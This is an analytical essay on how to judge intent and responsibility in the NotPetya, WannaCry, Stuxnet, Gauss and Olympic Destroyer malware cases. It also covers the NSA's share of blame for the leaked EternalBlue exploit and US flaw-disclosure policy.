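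Russia's embassy in London replied that the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The British statement did present its conclusions with almost no evidence, but the indictment later filled in much of the detail. No court has tested the indictment, but together with the technical evidence it leaves little doubt that GRU officers wrote and released NotPetya. It is reasonable to think that their superiors approved an attack of this size on Ukraine, but nobody has published an order.

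### What officials said about the harm abroad

The British statement of February 2018 is more precise than the American one, which came out within about a day of it. It says that the attack's "primary targets" were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that its "indiscriminate design caused it to spread further", to businesses elsewhere in Europe and in Russia. In other words, the malware could not distinguish its targets from other people's computers. The statement separately calls its release "reckless".

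The White House called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine and "a reckless and indiscriminate cyber-attack". It did not explain how the worm spread beyond Ukraine or which victims the attackers had wanted to hit.

Neither the British nor the American government claimed that Russia had aimed at Maersk, Merck or anyone else abroad. "Reckless" is a serious accusation, but it doesn't imply that Russia targeted them. "Indiscriminate" is more ambiguous, because it can describe a weapon that cannot distinguish between victims or attackers who do not care which victims they hit. The word has the first meaning in the British statement and could have either in the American one.

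The indictment seems to go further, but its wording is inconsistent. It lists "hundreds of worldwide victims" of NotPetya among those the unit "targeted", and two of its fraud charges accuse the officers of knowingly transmitting the malware to Heritage Valley's computers. Yet it also says that the worm reached Heritage Valley automatically through another victim's network, that the purpose was to disable Ukrainian organisations' computers, and that victims in other countries suffered because the malware "was designed to spread to connected networks". The wording of the charges probably reflects legal drafting, and it doesn't show that anyone behind the attack knew of the Pennsylvania hospital.

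Two other passages bear on the officers' state of mind. Prosecutors allege that the unit supported Russian policy "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", but that phrase describes everything the unit did between 2015 and 2019, including attacks on elections and the Olympics. The celebration took place on or about the day of the attack, and the officers may have been celebrating the chaos in Kyiv, the news from abroad or just that their program had worked.

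### Unforeseen, accepted or a warning?

NotPetya's authors had reason to expect some harm abroad. WannaCry had just shown what a worm with EternalBlue could do. The officers also had two months of data on who used M.E.Doc, and a foreign company's name would have been hard to miss in it. The case that they foresaw no harm abroad rests mainly on the features that limited the worm's spread and on the damage in Russia, which they presumably did not want.

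They also had experience with links between organisations. According to the indictment, the same unit broke into the network of Ukraine's State Treasury in late 2016 and used a dedicated link from there to get into the finance ministry. Frolov wrote malware for that operation and then parts of NotPetya. It is hard to believe that nobody on the team realised a worm might use such links too, and if nobody did, the team was negligent.

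At the other extreme, some analysts think the harm abroad was part of the plan. Craig Williams of Cisco told Wired in 2018 that NotPetya was a political message to companies doing business in Ukraine. The choice of a tax program fits this quite well, since paying tax in Ukraine was more or less what the victims had in common. The attack also had the effect such a message would aim for. Cisco's researchers advised companies with links to Ukraine to take extra care, which emptywheel (2017) read as advice to be suspicious of anything connected to the country.

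But a tax program was also the obvious way to reach Ukrainian businesses, whether or not the attackers had foreigners in mind. The ransom note contained no political message, and Russia denied any involvement. The attack could still have been a warning, because a government can expect people to guess who is threatening them. The only evidence for a warning, though, is the harm to foreign companies, which would have been the same if the attackers had not cared about them at all. The attack is also harder to explain as a warning to foreigners because it damaged Russia's own oil company.

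Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos and had studied the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, suggested a simpler explanation two days after the outbreak. He told Satter and colleagues that whoever was responsible had been "unconcerned" about the collateral damage. This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't show how much of the damage the attackers foresaw, and they may have foreseen the harm to some victims but not others.

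The attackers sent NotPetya to every M.E.Doc customer that connected, which made damage at the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies practically certain, so they must at least have accepted that damage. They probably also foresaw that the worm would spread from some of those offices to the companies' networks abroad. If they thought this almost certain, they accepted that harm too. If they thought the restart timer and the lack of internet scanning would keep most of the damage in Ukraine, they were reckless. The worm reached Heritage Valley through a connection that they had probably never heard of, so the public evidence supports at most recklessness there. A test report or a message in which the officers discussed foreign networks could change any of these judgements. The indictment cites neither, though prosecutors may have such evidence.

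## How much can code and first infections prove about intent?

Nobody has published the orders or test reports behind Stuxnet, WannaCry or NotPetya. The antivirus researcher Roel Schouwenberg argued in an article for Vice that nobody can conclusively prove motive without deep access to the organisation responsible, for example to its mission plan. Outsiders can't remove all doubt without that access, but they can often show that one explanation is much more likely than another if they compare how well each accounts for each clue.

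### How to weigh a clue

A clue helps only if it is more likely under some explanations than others. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter by the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer, gives the example of a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to decide which illness it is. A worm's foreign victims are similarly weak evidence of intent, because the worm could spread abroad whether the attackers wanted this, accepted it or never thought about it.

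Statisticians measure the strength of a clue with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of finding the clue if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the alternative is true. Balding, Fenton and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence*, recommend it for use in criminal cases. An investigator who already has some odds in mind can update them:

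odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator puts the odds that a worm was aimed at a certain power company at 1 to 4, or 20%. The investigator then learns that the first infected computer belonged to the company's maintenance contractor. If this is ten times as likely when the company was the target as when it wasn't, the odds rise to 10 to 4, and the probability is 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%.

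The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If they had been 1 to 20, the same clue would have raised the probability only to 33%. Balding and colleagues advise trying a range of starting values when no data can settle them, and investigators almost never have such data for worms. The ratio of ten is also a judgement, so the arithmetic is mainly useful for making investigators' assumptions explicit.

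Strong evidence may also support a claim other than the one in question. Balding and colleagues point out that evidence about whether a shoemark came from a suspect's shoe may show nothing about whether the suspect is guilty, or was even at the scene. Similarly, the code that WannaCry shared with earlier Lazarus malware is strong evidence of who wrote WannaCry, but it doesn't show whether they wanted hospitals to lose their computers.

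### Seven kinds of clue

The three outbreaks differ on almost everything that outsiders can examine:

| Clue | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Very narrow | None | None |
| Breadth of spread | Worldwide, mostly Iran | Worldwide | Ukraine and connected companies |
| Containment features | Copy limit, end date | Possible off switch | No internet scanning |
| Can victims undo the damage? | Not to broken rotors | Yes, with the key | Practically never |
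| First known victims | Firms in Iran | Not public | Users of Ukrainian tax software |
| Timing | Several releases over years | Days after a public exploit | Eve of a Ukrainian holiday |
| Testing quality | High, but with leftover code | Poor | Spread well, poor as ransomware |

A narrow **target check** is usually the best of these clues, because attackers who add one give up the chance to damage any machine that doesn't match. Stuxnet had such a check, and the American oil company Chevron found the worm on its network but suffered no damage. The check doesn't show why the attackers spared other machines. They may have cared about bystanders or worried that wider damage would attract investigators. The lack of a check suggests indifference, although attackers who knew too little about their target could not have written one.

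**Breadth of spread** is weaker evidence. In *Limiting Viral Spread*, Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) compared Stuxnet with NotPetya to find out whether outsiders can tell from code if an attacker tried to limit the harm. They accept that a worm's ability to spread doesn't by itself show a lack of care, but they treat NotPetya's collection of Ukrainian organisations' identification numbers as a sign that its creators meant it to spread widely. Attackers who wanted to pick a few victims from a large pool would have collected the same numbers.

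Other hackers have limited their attacks to selected victims. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel et al., 2021) describes how Russian state hackers put a backdoor in software made by SolarWinds, an American company, which gave them a way into thousands of organisations. They then disabled almost all of these backdoors without using them. The hackers behind NotPetya apparently could have done the same, and their failure to do so counts against them.

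Containment features show that somebody thought about the spread, which is evidence against the idea that the developers never foresaw it. They are weaker evidence that the developers wanted to protect bystanders. A copy limit also helps a secret operation stay secret, and WannaCry's kill switch may have been only a failed attempt to avoid analysis. Developers can also add a limit for show, so one that barely restrains the worm should count for little.

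Irreversible damage is evidence against extortion as the motive, because victims stop paying once they hear that nobody gets their files back. The damage could also be accidental, since criminals write buggy software too. A lost key could easily be a mistake, but NotPetya's code for overwriting the start of a disk is much harder to explain that way. Reversible damage doesn't prove mild intentions, since a hospital that gets its files back after a week has still gone a week without them.

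The first victims may be the target, a route to it or just the easiest computers to infect. The five organisations that Stuxnet infected first were probably a route to its target. Investigators also depend on the samples they happen to recover, and an attacker can mislead them by starting a worm from a stranger's hacked computer.

People tend to read more into an attack's timing than they should. Suppose an analyst would see significance in an attack on any of 20 holidays and anniversaries, or on the day before one. Those are about 40 days in the year, so a random date would match 11% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a match therefore can't be higher than about nine, and it is lower if attackers with a political motive often ignore the calendar. Timestamps inside files are also easy to fake.

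WannaCry shows how hard it is to interpret signs of poor testing. In May 2017 the British computer scientist Alan Woodward listed several signs that its developers were inexperienced. WannaCry contained code to give each victim a separate Bitcoin address, but a timing bug meant it never worked, so victims saw the default addresses. He also listed the manual unlocking and the borrowed spreading code. Woodward doubted that this work was good enough for Lazarus and suggested that amateurs might have assembled the worm. Another possibility was that it had escaped early, though Woodward called this "pure speculation".

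Later evidence pointed firmly to Lazarus, so the code's poor quality had been a bad guide to authorship. It is not much better as a guide to intent, because haste, indifference and an early escape all produce poor code. The broken address routine does offer some evidence of intent, because developers who try to tell their victims apart probably expect some of them to pay. This weakens the White House's argument that the shared addresses showed little interest in money.

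### Why related clues don't multiply

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), Giulio D'Agostini's introduction to probability in forensics, shows that likelihood ratios multiply when the clues are independent, but many clues about worms are not.

Suppose the investigator in the illustration also learns that most of the infected computers are in the power company's region. Taken alone, this too might be ten times likelier if the authors were targeting the company. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 100 to 4, or 96%. But a worm that starts at a local contractor will probably infect that region first, whatever its authors want. The correct calculation is

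combined ratio = ratio for the contractor × ratio for the map, given the contractor

If the map is equally likely under both hypotheses once the contractor is known, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 71%. If the map adds a little evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 15 to 4, a probability of 79%. Both probabilities are well below 96%.

Pieces of evidence in the real cases also depend on one another. NotPetya's entry through Ukrainian tax software explains much of the damage in Ukraine, so the entry point and the damage are not two separate proofs that the attackers were targeting the country. The signs of inexperience that Woodward identified may also have a single cause, because a developer in a hurry could easily have left the bug, put off automating the keys and borrowed the code. Balding and colleagues suggest diagramming which pieces of evidence depend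 on which before combining them.

### Gauss and the payload nobody could open

Authors can also hide the most useful clue. Gauss was a spying program that Kaspersky analysed in 2012, and part of it was an encrypted payload that would open only on a particular kind of machine. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how this worked:

1. When someone plugged in an infected USB stick, the program listed the folders in the computer's search path. It added any program folders whose names began with a character beyond "z", such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or a tilde.
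2. It joined these names in pairs, added some fixed data and put each result through a hash function about 10,000 times. A hash function turns text into a short code that is practically impossible to turn back into the text.
3. It compared the codes with one stored in the program and stopped if none matched.
4. If one did match, it hashed the same pair of names with different fixed data to produce the key to the payload.

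Analysts could read a description of Stuxnet's target in its code, but Gauss contained only a hash of one. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of names without success. The main obstacle was that nobody knew which names to try. Repeated hashing slowed the guessing, but a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could still test 100,000 combinations every second.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *On Gauss* (2012) that the designers wanted to avoid the detailed public analysis that Stuxnet had received. The designers would also have known that the payload was very unlikely to run on a bystander's computer. But even this lock relied on a proxy for the intended target, since it would have opened on any machine with the same two folder names.

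The lock on Gauss's encrypted payload is very strong evidence of narrow targeting, because it would be useless to someone who wanted general disruption. But it also conceals the target and the harm. Kaspersky noted that the encrypted section was big enough to contain a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, which shows only that such an attack was possible. Kaspersky also reported that most known infections were in Lebanon and that the readable part of Gauss could steal data from customers of several Lebanese banks. That suggests an interest in the banks, but the locked payload could have had another purpose.

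Schouwenberg said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that even if researchers broke the encryption and opened the payload, they might never learn which configuration the attackers were targeting. Outsiders can read an ordinary target check, although it protects bystanders less reliably than this encryption does.

### Olympic Destroyer and planted clues

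On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer deleted data from thousands of the Games' computers. Its file-wiping code looked much like code Lazarus had used. Kaspersky considered this weak evidence of a link to Lazarus, but then found evidence that seemed much stronger.

Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a Rich header, a hidden list of the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same developers had built both. But somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a programming package from the 1990s, while the wiper contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The wiper also referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when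 Visual Studio 6 came out.

Kaspersky also found a version with a header that appeared genuine. According to its timestamp, the attackers built it more than an hour and a half after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. They were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while the password here was "123".

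The copied header was about equally likely whether Lazarus had built the wiper or someone was framing Lazarus, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The mismatch did help distinguish them, because a mismatch would be very unlikely if Lazarus had built the program in the usual way. But exposing the forgery didn't show who had done it. The US Department of Justice later accused two GRU officers, Andrienko and Pliskin, of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

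These attackers made mistakes that more careful ones might not have made. Heuer advises analysts to rate each clue by how easily someone could fake it. He also warns them not to rule out deception just because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs.

### Is intent as easy to fake?

The stated motive is easy to fake. NotPetya's disguise as ransomware required only a ransom note and a Bitcoin address, and it fooled researchers for a few days at most. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, a speech announcing the charges, called the disguise a "false flag", although it disguised the attack's purpose, not its author.

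Clues in the working parts of malware are harder to fake than a Rich header, which is very easy to copy because it has no effect on what the program does. Attackers who want to appear to have a single target must write a payload that leaves other systems unharmed, and if they want to appear indifferent to bystanders, they must actually harm some.

Attackers can fake carelessness more easily than care. Those who wanted worldwide damage could make their worm look like a local attack that got out of hand by launching it through a local program and adding a weak limit on its spread. Attackers who were merely careless can't make their worm look precise afterwards, because antivirus companies already have copies.

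Schouwenberg suspects a subtler deception in NotPetya: its creators may have included EternalBlue so that the public would blame the NSA. He argues that the worm spread mostly through stolen passwords, so it hardly needed the exploit. But EternalBlue was publicly available and could infect unpatched computers for which the worm had no password. The creators would therefore have been nearly as likely to include it without the propaganda motive. Schouwenberg concedes that he has no conclusive evidence.

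### Standards for responsible operations

Because intent is so hard to prove, several proposals call for judging how attackers design and run their operations. In Lawfare in August 2021, Adams and colleagues urged governments to test their tools thoroughly and choose targets carefully. They say a worm should have clear boundaries, check its surroundings before acting and include a kill switch its operators can use at any time. They also say hackers should not use sensitive equipment such as medical devices, even just to reach other targets, and should secure their backdoors against criminals.

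Adams and colleagues' example of bad practice is the Chinese operation against Microsoft Exchange email servers, which the United States blamed on the Chinese government in 2021. The hackers put backdoors with easily guessed passwords on any vulnerable server they could find, leaving tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. This was spying, but its victims could have mistaken it for preparation for an attack. Adams and colleagues therefore want their standards to make intent clearer as well as reduce damage.

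Kaminska and colleagues propose a simpler rule, that states should design cyber operations so that they don't inflict damage indiscriminately. The rule applies whether the damage was planned or resulted from a coding error or negligence. This avoids the problem of proving intent, but it treats an attacker who wanted the harm the same as one who made a mistake.

In April 2023, the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, described its standards in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. The force says that its operations are "accountable, precise and calibrated" and that it designs its tools to be predictable and controllable. The Record reported that Britain contrasted these operations with "reckless" ones such as NotPetya. But the force generally doesn't acknowledge its operations, partly because it wants adversaries to be unsure what has happened to them.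 Ministers, judges and a parliamentary committee have some oversight, but outsiders can't compare the force's claims with its code. Keeping adversaries unsure also conflicts with the idea that responsible operations should make intent clearer.

Early drafts of a UN working group's report listed growing automation in cyber operations as a concern, but the final version of March 2021 left it out because governments did not agree on it. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, notes that there is still no commonly accepted framework for deciding whether a cyberattack was responsible.

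### Does careful design prove careful intent?

The fact that Stuxnet withheld its payload outside Natanz doesn't support Kaminska and colleagues' conclusion that its spread was very probably unintentional. Developers who trust their target check have less reason to worry about where the worm goes, so they might accept a wide spread more readily than developers without such a check.

Careful design also doesn't make the intended harm acceptable. A worm that opened the gates of one dam and affected nothing else would meet most of these technical standards, even if it drowned the people downstream. The designers also may not be the people who decide how to use the worm. In 2010, Stuxnet still checked for a narrow target, while its makers added more aggressive ways to spread.

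Careless design is not conclusive either. Adams and colleagues say that a single misfire doesn't prove that a state group is irresponsible, and that outsiders should look at its behaviour over time. But the public record of that behaviour is skewed because precisely targeted attacks are easier to hide, according to Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A government that ran nine precise operations and one reckless one might be known only for the reckless one.

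Internal records would be much better evidence. Adams and colleagues want governments to log what their hackers do, and the National Cyber Force describes several stages at which officials weigh an operation's risks before approving it. Such records could show whether anyone raised the danger to bystanders and what the others decided. But the operators control the records and have little reason to release them after a mistake.

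## Are the makers of a leaked capability responsible for its later use?

WannaCry and NotPetya both spread with EternalBlue, an exploit that neither group of attackers had developed. The NSA had used it for years to spy on foreign computers before the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it. The people who released the worms are responsible for what they did with the exploit. Whether the NSA shares responsibility depends on what it knew about the danger, how well it guarded the exploit and what it did after losing it.

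### How EternalBlue became public

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2012 or before | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first batch of NSA tools |
| Not public | The NSA warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry breaks out |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya breaks out |

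The first date is an inference from a Washington Post report that the NSA had used the exploit "for more than five years", quoted in Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. Some NSA staff thought the exploit was so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine, but the agency kept it secret.

The first tools the Shadow Brokers published attacked products from the network equipment makers Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators doubted the two popular explanations for how the group got the tools, which were a leak by an insider like Edward Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers are or how they got the tools.

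Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. The date of that warning is missing, and it matters. If the agency knew in August 2016 that the thieves had EternalBlue, it may have left Microsoft's customers exposed for months without telling the company, but if it found out early in 2017, it acted quickly.

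### A group that had related tools a year earlier

At least one group of outsiders besides the Shadow Brokers had NSA tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a spying group, also known as APT3, that used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked a school or university in Belgium an hour later. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links the group to China.

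Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two unpatched Windows flaws. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance, the second NSA exploit in NotPetya. Microsoft did not know about the other until Symantec reported it in September 2018. As far as anyone knows, Buckeye did not have EternalBlue itself, but it was exploiting the EternalRomance flaw, which the NSA also used, a year before Microsoft fixed it.

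Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar was newer than the one the Shadow Brokers leaked, and the group never used the program that the NSA used to manage its tools. Symantec therefore thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye could also have got them from an insider or a poorly secured NSA server, but Symantec found less support for either explanation. Symantec called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and then using them against others, according to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*.

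If Symantec is right, better security at the NSA would not have prevented this loss. An agency that uses a cyberweapon against a capable opponent may be giving that opponent a copy of it.

### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

An agency that finds a software flaw can tell the vendor, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it. In 2010 the US government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh that choice. In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the criteria, including how widely people used the affected system, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and how likely someone else was to find the flaw. The NSA's director said the government disclosed 91% of the flaws it found.

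The NSA could have found EternalBlue before the process began, because "more than five years" before 2017 could mean 2009. Schneier infers from the five years of use that the NSA found it afterwards, which doesn't follow. It is not publicly known whether the agencies ever reviewed this flaw.

Researchers have tried to measure how often somebody else finds the same flaw. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues examined more than 4,300 disclosed flaws and estimated that others rediscover 15 to 20% of them within a year. A RAND study of a much smaller set put the figure below 6%. If the yearly rate r stays constant, then

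chance of rediscovery within n years = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Over five years, this gives 56 to 67% with Schneier's range and at most 27% with RAND's. People inside the NSA reply that the agency uses whole classes of flaws that outside researchers don't know about. But the calculation leaves out theft and copying, which is how EternalBlue and probably Buckeye's tools got out.

On 15 November 2017 the White House published the process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to concern about lost hacking tools that attackers had since used around the world. The charter makes disclosing a flaw the default "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Intelligence, military and civilian agencies sit on the review board, and the NSA provides its secretariat. A critic quoted in FCW's *White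 House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) objected that the charter is "policy not law", so any administration could change it.

Congress has since required annual reports. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives only two figures. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, and ten of these were cases it had reconsidered from earlier years, so it had known about roughly a quarter of them for some time. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 have been patched. The number of flaws the government kept is secret, and Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of the review. Without those numbers, outsiders can't check whether a figure near 91% still holds.

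AI has put the process under new strain. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that software vendors and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. In July the government opened GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, with the NSA among its partners, that collects flaws found with AI and coordinates repairs. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, points out that no public rule settles who may delay telling the vendor about a flaw sent to the clearinghouse. Schlangen wants Congress to make immediate notice the default and to require that any request for delay go through the older process.

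Daniel once defended that process from the White House, but he and Jason Healey now argue that it must change because AI is finding so many flaws (Daniel, 2026, *After the Flood*). The case for keeping flaws secret rested partly on others being unlikely to find them, which is harder to believe as discovery gets easier. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how vendors may fix flaws before agencies get much use from them. Private researchers are already giving vendors less time to fix flaws. From February 2027, Google's Project Zero team will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028 it will publish them after 30 days (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

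### The case against the NSA

The NSA did not write the faulty Windows code, but it knew about the fault and left everyone exposed to it, including American hospitals and the US military. It also turned the fault into a reliable exploit, which saved later attackers most of the hard work. WannaCry's developers had attacked at least six organisations earlier that year with stolen passwords, but they could not have infected 200,000 computers that way.

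The agency then failed to guard the exploit. A former senior US official, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, said that the NSA "certainly failed to build an environment that protected these extraordinary secrets". Nobody has published how the theft happened, so it is hard to judge whether the agency was careless or faced a thief whom reasonable security would not have stopped. But the agency was protecting several such tools, and it lost many of them.

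The NSA could also foresee the danger. According to IBTimes UK, a former NSA employee told the Washington Post that all of the Pentagon's networks would be at risk if a foreign target noticed the exploit and used it to attack America. This is close to what happened, except that the attackers hit hospitals and shipping companies. The NSA plainly didn't want this harm and can't have been certain of it. But if its staff discussed the risk of reuse and the agency kept the exploit for years without adequate protection, it was reckless and not just negligent.

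### Stolen missiles and lost bombs

Two days after WannaCry broke out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported. The comparison captures the failure to guard a dangerous thing. In other respects it is misleading:

- An army that loses a missile has one fewer and can count what is missing. The NSA still had EternalBlue after the theft and could have failed to notice it.
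- A stolen missile can be fired once. Anyone can copy an exploit without limit.
- Nobody can make a city immune to Tomahawks by installing an update, whereas Microsoft's patch made a computer immune to EternalBlue.
- A missile does not depend on a mistake by a third party. EternalBlue depended on Microsoft's, which Smith's comparison conveniently leaves out.

Robert Graham has compared leaked exploits with lost bombs. A lost bomb stays dangerous for years, and whoever lost it ought to tell people where it is. The comparison fits the period between the theft and the patch fairly well. But a lost bomb can kill a farmer who hits it with a plough, without anyone choosing to attack, whereas EternalBlue harmed hospitals only because somebody built it into the WannaCry worm and, unless the worm escaped by accident, released it.

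Both comparisons suggest that an agency should account for what it has lost and warn those in danger. The NSA did this only in part, though neither comparison settles how much blame it deserves.

### Replies on the agency's behalf

The attackers' own choices reduce the NSA's share of the blame but don't remove it. Ordinarily, people who commit a crime bear more of the blame than those who made it easier. But an armoury exists partly to keep weapons from people who would misuse them, so a guard who leaves it unlocked is partly to blame if someone takes a gun and shoots somebody.

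Defenders also point out that Microsoft had released the patch 31 days before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Security experts told Reuters that the NSA had acted responsibly by informing Microsoft, and that the Shadow Brokers and users who had not patched were more directly responsible. The Department of Homeland Security had also run what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" about the patch. Even Schneier, a strong critic of the NSA, credits its warning to Microsoft with preventing "a true disaster".

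However, the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was or that thieves had an exploit for it. Computer owners had to decide which patches to install first without knowing why this one should take priority. The patch also came too late for anyone the NSA's secrecy had exposed before March 2017, including Buckeye's victims.

The last reply is that the intelligence was valuable. Unnamed NSA officials said they needed EternalBlue for foreign intelligence, and a former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". If that intelligence prevented a war or a terrorist attack, keeping the flaw secret might have been right even with hindsight. Outsiders can't test this, since the government has not said what it learned. James Lewis, a former US official, argued that "hobbling the NSA won't make us any safer". But the NSA could have kept the exploit for a shorter time without giving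 up such work. Schneier proposed keeping flaws for at most six months, or a year in exceptional cases, and replacing them with a steady supply of new ones.

Even if the agency was justified in keeping the flaw secret, that would not excuse poor security around it. The more valuable and dangerous the exploit was, the better the agency should have protected it.

### What the Baltimore dispute shows about causes

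On 7 May 2019 ransomware called RobbinHood locked thousands of computers belonging to the city of Baltimore. Later that month the New York Times reported that EternalBlue had been a key component of the attack, citing experts briefed on the case. Within a week Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said the NSA had told him there was no evidence of this. Joe Stewart, an independent malware analyst, then examined a sample of the ransomware and found neither EternalBlue nor any other way for it to spread by itself. He thought the attackers might still have used the exploit separately, but that this was not very likely.

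A critic who blames the NSA for the damage would need to show that the attackers used EternalBlue and that they would have done much less harm without it. The public evidence doesn't even establish that they used it. Finding the exploit on the city's network would not have proved that these attackers used it, because by 2019 many unrelated criminals were using it. Intruders with an administrator's password can also install ransomware across a network without any exploit.

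Even if the attackers did depend on EternalBlue, Baltimore had almost 26 months to install the patch before the attack, compared with two months for WannaCry's victims. The NSA's mistake would then have been one of the causes, but the city's failure to patch would explain much more of the harm. A maker's share of responsibility should shrink as others get a fair chance to protect themselves.

The common claim that leaked NSA tools "caused" both outbreaks is much closer to the truth for WannaCry than for NotPetya. Without EternalBlue, one of those tools, WannaCry would probably have remained a small extortion scheme. The NotPetya attackers already controlled the updates of M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting program, and their worm could also spread with stolen passwords, so they would have done enormous damage anyway.

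### Who owes what

Blame depends on what people knew and chose, but someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to warn or repair because nobody else can do it. If a thief had defeated excellent security at the NSA, the agency would deserve no blame for the theft, but it would have been the only party that could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix.

| Party | Main ground for blame | Duty to warn or repair |
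|---|---|---|
| NSA (originator) | Kept a flaw it knew was dangerous, and lost the exploit | Tell Microsoft at once and the public how urgent the patch is |
| Shadow Brokers | Gave a working exploit to everyone | Warn vendors about anything else they hold |
| The worms' authors | Released code made to damage strangers' computers | Stop the spread and help victims recover |
| Microsoft (vendor) | Wrote the flaw, though all large programs have some | Supply a patch that customers can actually use |
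| System owners | Left known flaws open, if they could have closed them | Patch or isolate machines and protect those who depend on them |

The people who wrote the worms deserve the most blame, followed by the Shadow Brokers, who published the exploit instead of reporting the flaw. The order of the other three depends on the victim. A hospital that ignored a free patch for two months is in a different position from one that ran an old version of Windows, for which Microsoft released a public patch only after WannaCry broke out. Patients had no say in any of this, so the hospital's failure can't reduce what anyone else owes them.

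Blaming owners for every missing patch has also become less fair. In April 2026 alone, an AI model found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, and Microsoft's engineers could not keep up, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt. Owners also take a risk when they install fixes in a hurry. Hendrix and Faler report that rushed patching may have caused a run of outages in November, including at JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration.

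### Captured drones, copied designs and commercial chips

States also lose weapons to their enemies. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of it. The United States modelled its LUCAS attack drone on Iran's Shahed-136. If a LUCAS hit a school, hardly anyone would hold the Shahed's designers responsible. Likewise, American designers should not be held responsible for what Iran does with a copy of their drone.

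The designers of a copied weapon bear less responsibility than the makers of a leaked exploit, mostly because the copier makes more of the decisions. The copier needs its own factory, software and crews, while a criminal could use EternalBlue within days of downloading it. For an autonomous weapon, the copier also sets the target profile and the area of attack, and those choices usually matter most when the weapon hits an unintended target. The original designers would bear a larger share of responsibility if the copier used their targeting software unchanged and a fault in it caused the strike.

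A captured weapon that still works is closer to EternalBlue. Its original owner could reduce the danger before launch, for example by making a drone erase its software when it loses contact or require a code before it will arm. But the owner can't offer the next victims anything like a patch. A military that sends autonomous weapons over enemy territory can easily foresee that some will land intact, so it should take such precautions.

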